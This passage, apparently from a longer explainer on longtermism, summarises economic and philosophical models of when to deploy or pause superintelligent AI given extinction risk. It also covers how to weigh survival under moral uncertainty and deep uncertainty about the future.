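so it is worth waiting ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for several billion. He concluded that utilitarians who count everyone's good should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

This calculation assumes that the danger passes. If existential risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, surviving this century would be worth only about six centuries like ours, and one percentage point would be worth about six years.

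*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or even war, and traces that belief to Bostrom's 2003 argument. The economist Charles Jones has analyzed AI in the ordinary way, as a choice in which people accept some risk of death for a higher income.

### When to switch the machine off

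Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but could end humanity. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a probability *d* of killing everyone. After *T* years, society switches the AI off. If people have survived, they consume *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*) per year from then on. Expected welfare is proportional to

**e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),**

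where the first factor is the chance of survival and *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*. Death counts as zero.

Using the AI for slightly longer adds welfare at a rate of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also risks losing everything, which costs *d* × *u*(*c*). Society should therefore continue as long as

***u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g*/*d*.**

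The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is roughly 6. If the AI adds 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*d* is 10, and society should use it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

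At a 1% risk, how long to continue depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, with today's consumption set at 1. Life today is then worth 6, and no amount of consumption can raise that above 7.

| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Extinction risk accepted |
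|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones gives results for 1, 2 and 3. The row for 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider central, follows from the same formula.

In Jones's model with logarithmic utility, a total one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting if the yearly risk is 1%, but at 2% no risk is worth taking. Jones made up both yearly figures as illustrations. Nobody can estimate the danger of future AI that precisely, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

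Poorer people have more to gain from growth. Suppose γ is 2, the yearly risk is 2%, and someone consumes half as much as the average American. A year of life is then worth 2.5 years of that person's consumption. By Jones's rule, they should want to use the AI for more than five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction, although the average American should accept none.

### More money or more years

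In a second model by Jones, society chooses between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The top row uses a γ of 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
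|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality is worth far more than infinite wealth, because extra consumption soon adds little to a good year, while each extra good year is worth about as much as the one before. Lower mortality also directly offsets the gamble's risk of death, since both affect life expectancy.

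Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, shows where most of the increase comes from. If people discount their future by 1% a year and also have a 1% yearly chance of dying, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years at full value. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. The gamble breaks even when

**(1 − risk) × 67 = 50,**

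which gives a risk of 25%. The greater wealth accounts for the few percentage points above that.

In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future are more cautious about AI if it brings only wealth. But if AI also halves mortality, reducing the discount rate to almost nothing raises the acceptable risk to about 91%. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that even with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

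These results don't refute Bostrom's case for patience, because the model doesn't include the option of waiting. If society could adopt a safer AI fifty years later, almost all future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until it is safer might be best.

Houlden points out that extra people also offset the risk. If using AI increased the population each year by a larger percentage than the yearly chance of extinction, someone maximising total welfare would never switch it off. This resembles repeatedly tossing a coin that slightly more than doubles the world's welfare on heads and ends humanity on tails. Each toss has a positive expected value, but humanity has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving ten.

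### If life improves anyway

The first of Jones's models assumes that growth stops when people stop using the AI. Houlden instead lets consumption keep growing by 2% a year without AI. People then have less to gain from using the AI and more to lose, because their future without it is richer. In the almost logarithmic case, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

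Houlden also considers a six-month pause before society starts using an AI that would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. Safety research during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value, because society would then use the AI for a long time and get more benefit from making it safer. Even then, it helps only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. Houlden estimated the ideal length of a pause, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected those results. After the correction, the ideal length is above zero in some cases where it was originally zero.

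### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers the same choice for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine everyone else will eventually die too. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He thinks comparing it to Russian roulette is misleading.

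In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now is then better than never launching it if

**(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,**

or if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97.1%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%. But the limit can be high even if life extension is unlikely. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the limit would still be 77%. Even a 1% chance would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone.

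These high limits come from counting the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years as about 18. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%.

### How long to wait

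People can also launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Let *p* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m* the yearly chance of dying from something else. Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about *r* × *p*. It also costs about *m* × (1 − *p*), because people who die during that year miss a launch that might have saved them. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, at

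***p* ≈ *m*/(*m* + *r*).**

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, since people have 40 years left to live on average. The second column below comes from his exact version of this formula, and the waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 50%, with 3% discounting |
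|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

People don't need to wait long if safety research is fast, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. In the model, the optimal wait is therefore longest when the risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress. With 1% progress a year and no discounting, the model's optimal policy is to launch at once even if there is a 50% chance that everyone will die.

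These waits are probably too short, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The model's yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but only about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), less than 1% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today have decades before they reach old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, the launch threshold in the 10% row would be a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best threshold probably lies between the two.

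In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it directly. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for another year, after which progress slows. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research lowers it by 5% a year before the system exists. The best plan is to pause for about nine months before deploying the system. If society could also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

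The advice to hurry depends on that guess about safety research. If having the finished system sped up that research only slightly, there would be much less reason to rush. The model also assumes that developers who hurry can still stop. Racing could make stopping harder, because a company that pauses may lose its lead.

Bostrom finds that it is better to let the launch date depend on safety tests than to fix it in advance. Developers can launch earlier if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But the tests in his model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and he notes that they are useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

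### The people left out

Bostrom's 2003 paper already included a version of his 2026 conclusion, even though that conclusion seems to contradict the earlier paper. He wrote in 2003 that people who care mainly about the living have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before new technology can help, so they should care how soon that technology arrives. In 2026 he changed whose good his main calculation counts.

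If eight billion people each gained about 1,360 years, they would gain roughly 10¹³ years of life in total. The 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom once estimated for the Earth would contain 10¹⁸ years. Someone who gave a year of a future person's life one hundred-thousandth of the weight of a living person's year would value the two totals equally. Accepting a very high risk therefore makes sense only if one gives future people almost no weight or doubts that so many would ever live.

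Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal case for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says these caveats are not enough. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

Häggström also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want. Many living people care about future generations, so even a theory that counts only the living could give humanity's survival extra weight. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic says almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their current citizens than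 on the distant future. Both may be right, since people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still refuse to risk ending humanity.

The model also fails to distinguish a 20% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 20% of people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Jones also treats the two as equivalent, but says that many people disagree and that this could justify more caution. If 20% of people died, the survivors could rebuild, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars.

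The model also includes no outcome worse than death. A failed launch might leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, or create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. These possibilities would lower the acceptable risk. But AI systems that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so Bostrom thinks the acceptable chance of losing control could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

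### Who should decide?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing this. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

Getting a majority to agree could be difficult because people have different amounts to gain. Suppose safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years left to live should want a launch once the risk is down to 65%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is 13%. People who are poor or ill also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner.

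Someone might reply that the young deserve priority because the old have already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this view seems plausible mainly because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom expects concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents to roughly cancel out.

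### Pausing in practice

Bostrom lists many ways that even a pause of the right length could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly once the pause ended. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban could become permanent, or enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of political control.

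He thinks a pause by the leading developer would have the fewest of these problems, though it would end when a competitor caught up. A government ban could last longer but might exempt the military. An international agreement could prevent that exemption, but it would need effective inspections, and countries might find it hard to end.

A short pause would be easier to end, and Bostrom's assumptions give a rough estimate of what a 90-day pause could achieve. If research on the finished system lowers an initial 20% risk at a rate of 70% a year, the risk falls to about 15% over the pause. At 5% a year, it falls only to about 19.7%. About 15 million people would die during the pause, or 0.2% of those alive. Someone who counts only living people should accept the pause if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, which it does in both cases, though only just at the slower rate.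 Someone who counts a billion years of future life should accept it for a reduction of one in four billion.

Those figures apply only if competitors don't overtake the developer while it waits. Bostrom thinks the front-runner leads by a few months at most. It might therefore be able to wait 90 days on its own, but a pause of a year or more would probably require an agreement with its rivals.

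## Acting while the question is open

A pause in AI development, like any other protection against extinction, preserves a future that might be good or bad. Nobody knows which it will be, and philosophers disagree about how to judge whether a future is good. But governments and donors can't wait for the answers, because doing nothing also affects whether humanity survives.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

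Extinction is probably irreversible, but if humanity survives, it can learn more and change course. The benefit of being able to choose later, with better information, is called option value. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should therefore preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. MacAskill added in 2014 that a surviving humanity could still let itself die out later.

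Suppose that a surviving humanity is equally likely to have a future worth +1 or one worth −1, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is then 0. But if people would correct half of the bad futures, bringing their value up to 0, it becomes

**0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25.**

Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and that a good future is worth 1, a bad one −1, and extinction 0. If future people would correct half of the bad futures, raising their value to 0, the expected value of survival is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If they would correct only 2%, it is 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01. Survival is better than extinction as long as the chance of a bad future is below two in three in the first case, or about 50.5% in the second. In the second case, the option value of letting future people make corrections could therefore only settle a very close call.

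The main objection is that the worst futures are the least likely to be corrected. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis, points out that people would need both the ability and the motivation to change course. A cruel dictator might lack the motivation, and people trapped in ruthless competition might lack the ability. A society with both would probably have avoided a terrible future in the first place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if settling space turned out to be a mistake, people would have to recognise this, put avoiding the mistake ahead of profit, and stop every group that wanted to go anyway. In their model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option value is only 0.07.

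Survivors could also ruin a future that was going well. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* calls this "option disvalue". If people mistakenly reduced 2% of the good futures to 0 and corrected 2% of the bad ones, the expected value would be 0 again.

Lukas Gloor makes the same objection in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, but still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Even a wise society might still face some risk of terrible suffering, which it could then reduce. Later generations might discover something that changes which dangers seem most serious. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that these generations might find suffering elsewhere in the universe and be able to relieve it. People who saw their future going badly would probably try to reform it before they considered ending it.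 If they turned 2% of the bad futures into good ones, the expected value would be 0.02 instead of 0.01.

Anyone who relies on this argument should care a great deal about how easily people could correct a bad future. Suppose there is an 80% chance of survival and people would correct 2% of bad futures. Raising the chance of survival to 90% adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising the share of bad futures corrected to 10% adds 0.032.

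### Weighing rival moral theories

In the earlier example, survival adds 90 people with a welfare of +5 and 10 with −5, which scores +400 on total utilitarianism and −50 on negative utilitarianism. Someone unsure which theory is right could follow the one they find more plausible. But Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that, with many theories to choose from, a person might give even their favourite only a 10% chance of being right. Following it could mean choosing an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

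Greaves and Ord instead examine a method that averages the theories' values, weighting each theory by one's credence in it, meaning the probability one gives it. With 80% credence in total utilitarianism and 20% in negative utilitarianism, survival is worth

**0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 50 = 310.**

This assumes that a point of suffering matters equally on both theories. For some theories, it is much less clear how to compare the stakes. Greaves and Ord compare four people at a welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The larger population is better by 200 points of total welfare, and the smaller is better by 25 points of average welfare. With equal credence in the total and average views, the larger population is better overall if a point of average welfare is worth the same as a point of total welfare. But the two need not be worth the same, and if a point of average welfare is worth a million times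 as much, the smaller population is better overall. Each view ranks the two populations the same way in either case.

One solution is to start from something the theories agree on. The total view and person-affecting views can agree on the value of making a living person better off, for example. Suppose that seven billion living people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Extinction here means only that no later generation is born. Otherwise humanity lasts a million years, with seven billion new people each century. The sacrifice costs as much welfare as seven million lives contain. On the total view, it also saves

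**7 × 10¹³ future lives × 10⁻⁵ = 700 million lives,**

so the net gain is 99 times the cost. On a view that counts only living people, there is a cost and no gain. Someone who gives the total view more than about 1% of the credence they give the person-affecting view should therefore make the sacrifice.

This ratio grows with the number of future people. Greaves and Ord show that however little credence one gives the total view and critical-level views, they outweigh average, variable-value and person-affecting views in large enough populations.

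Critical-level views can count against survival, however. Let *o* be one's credence in the total view, and 1 − *o* one's credence in a view with a critical level of *c*. Adding a person with welfare *u* is then worth

***o* × *u* + (1 − *o*) × (*u* − *c*) = *u* − (1 − *o*)*c*.**

This is the same as being certain of a critical-level view whose level is (1 − *o*)*c*. If *c* is 10 and *o* is 50%, the effective level is 5, and the 100 people in the example are worth 400 − 500 = −100. Someone who gives the total view a 50% chance can therefore still conclude that survival would be bad.

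Mogensen argues that weighting the plausible theories by our credence in them gives a more pessimistic verdict on survival than the total view does, at least if we leave aside the wild animals that people displace. Inequality might be bad or neutral, but nobody seriously thinks it is good in itself. Among views that judge each added life separately from everyone else's, the critical level might be zero or positive, but Mogensen knows of no plausible view on which it is negative. Credence in theories more pessimistic than the total view is therefore not offset by credence in more optimistic ones.

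The average view could favor the opposite choice if most other lives are bad. But one more life hardly changes the average wellbeing of a huge population, so by Greaves and Ord's reasoning this effect counts for very little. Mogensen notes that their result depends on how we compare the theories. MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling theories that lack a common unit so that each has equal stakes in the choice at hand. If two theories then disagree about which of two options is better, the one with more credence prevails.

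Inequality creates a further problem for the method. If we measure inequality by adding up the welfare gaps between every pair of people, it grows with the square of the population. Multiplying the example's population by ten raises total welfare from 400 to 4,000, but the sum of the gaps from 9,000 to 900,000. In a large enough future, even a slight credence in this measure would outweigh the total view and make survival bad, unless we rescaled the theories as the population grew.

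Greaves and Ord accept that one could reasonably reject a method that lets an unlikely theory decide everything. A tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't guide anyone's behaviour. But they think an honest inquirer should give the total view at least a 1% chance, which makes following it more like insuring a house against fire. Someone with a similar credence in the additive measure of inequality could defend following it in the same way, so the method gives no stable support to either survival or extinction.

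### When the odds are too vague

Moral theories aside, people may know too little about the distant future to say whether it will be good. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may have no information about its net value. Even forecasts of a single quantity soon become unreliable. Some demographers advise against projecting population more than about 30 years ahead, and Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance after five years. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, since anyone who could would already have it. If we respond by treating every good future as just as likely as an equally bad one, the long future has an expected value of zero.

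But inaccurate forecasts don't show that good and bad futures are equally likely. People may keep preferring happiness to misery even if nobody can predict their technology or politics. Kruus replies that such general principles might also stop holding. Lock-in would make forecasting easier, because we would only have to predict which values prevailed when it happened.

Kruus applies the argument to the $250 billion biosecurity programme described earlier, which would remove 1% of the risk of biological catastrophe. Kruus concludes that, on most estimates of the danger, a 50.1% chance that good lives will outnumber bad ones is enough for the programme to save a year of life for less than $100, roughly what it costs the best health charities. This does not follow from the paper's own formula. At 50.1%, the good and bad futures nearly cancel and only about a thousandth of the benefit remains,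 so each estimate of the cost per year of life should rise about a thousandfold. The published figures appear to omit that the programme removes only 1% of the risk.

The table gives the cost per year of life, with that factor restored, for three of the original risk estimates. The bottom row counts only people alive today.

| Chance that good lives outnumber bad | Danger of 2% per century | 0.014% | 0.008% |
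|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives are good | $0.13 | $18 | $31 |
| 80% | $0.42 | $60 | $104 |
| 50.1% | $125 | $18,000 | $31,000 |
| 50% | $3,125 | $450,000 | $780,000 |

The programme passes Kruus's test if it costs less than $100 on four of the six original estimates, which requires a chance of about 81%. If Thorstad's doubts about such calculations are correct, the costs would be higher still.

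A larger future makes a small difference in probability matter more. Kruus calculates that with 10²⁴ future lives, a 50.00000001% chance of a good future would give the future an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives. But nobody can distinguish that chance from 49.99999999%, which would make the expected value −10¹⁴ lives.

Some philosophers conclude that we shouldn't use a single probability here. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) describes the standard approach as estimating every long-term effect, adding them up and choosing the best option. Mogensen calls this naive because our uncertainty is too deep for one precise number. The alternative is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose we can say only that the chance of a good future is between 40% and 60%. If a good future is worth +1, a bad one −1 and extinction 0, the expected value of survival lies between −0.2 and +0.2.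 On one common rule, survival is better than extinction only if it is better for every probability in the range, so in this example survival is neither better nor worse.

The two options aren't equally good either. With exactly even odds, correcting 2% of the bad futures was enough to make survival better. With the vague odds, the same correction only moves the range to about −0.19 to +0.21, so we still can't tell whether survival is better.

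*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests that we set aside the beneficiaries for whom we can't tell which option is best, and decide based on the rest. Preventing a pandemic would clearly help people alive now, so this approach could support it even if we don't know whether the distant future will be good. But the benefits counted would no longer be astronomical, and pandemic prevention would have to compete with health charities at costs like those in the table's bottom row. The approach can also rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues argue that people who follow it can still avoid a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off.

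According to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, DiGiovanni goes further and argues that nobody has a justified answer to whether any particular work makes the long-run future better. The competition offers up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

### What optimists and pessimists can both support

People who can make at least rough judgments about the future may agree on what to do even if they disagree about its overall value. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. The optimist thinks a surviving humanity would have an 80% chance of a good future, and the pessimist thinks it would have a 20% chance. Good and bad futures are again worth +1 and −1. The table shows how much value each thinks an action would add.

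| Effect of the action | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Survival becomes 1 percentage point more likely | +0.006 | −0.006 |
| A good future, given survival, becomes 1 point more likely | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Both | +0.022 | +0.010 |

A sealed refuge that only helped a few people outlast a disaster would belong in the first row, so the pessimist would oppose it. Preventing a permanent dictatorship could belong in the second, and *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) recommends it to both camps. An optimist wants to prevent such a regime because it would waste humanity's potential, and a pessimist because it could cause enormous suffering that nobody could stop. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar case for work on AI. If AI might run a long-lasting civilisation whether or not humans survive, that civilisation is worth improving even if its expected value is negative.

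Baumann also recommends avoiding wars between great powers. Such wars could lead to extinction, but they could also leave survivors with a worse future, so avoiding them could belong in the third row. The pessimist should support peace if it makes a good future at least about 0.4 points more likely for each point it adds to survival. But if countries avoided war by submitting to a tyrant, and this made a good future one point less likely, the optimist would lose 0.010 and the pessimist 0.022, even though humanity would be more likely to survive.

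Baumann also proposes persuading people to care about every being that can suffer. This should make cruelty and neglect less common, whatever one expects of the future overall. But greater compassion also gives ruthless people more to threaten, as when Alice threatens Bob's animals, so both camps also have a reason to work on preventing such threats.
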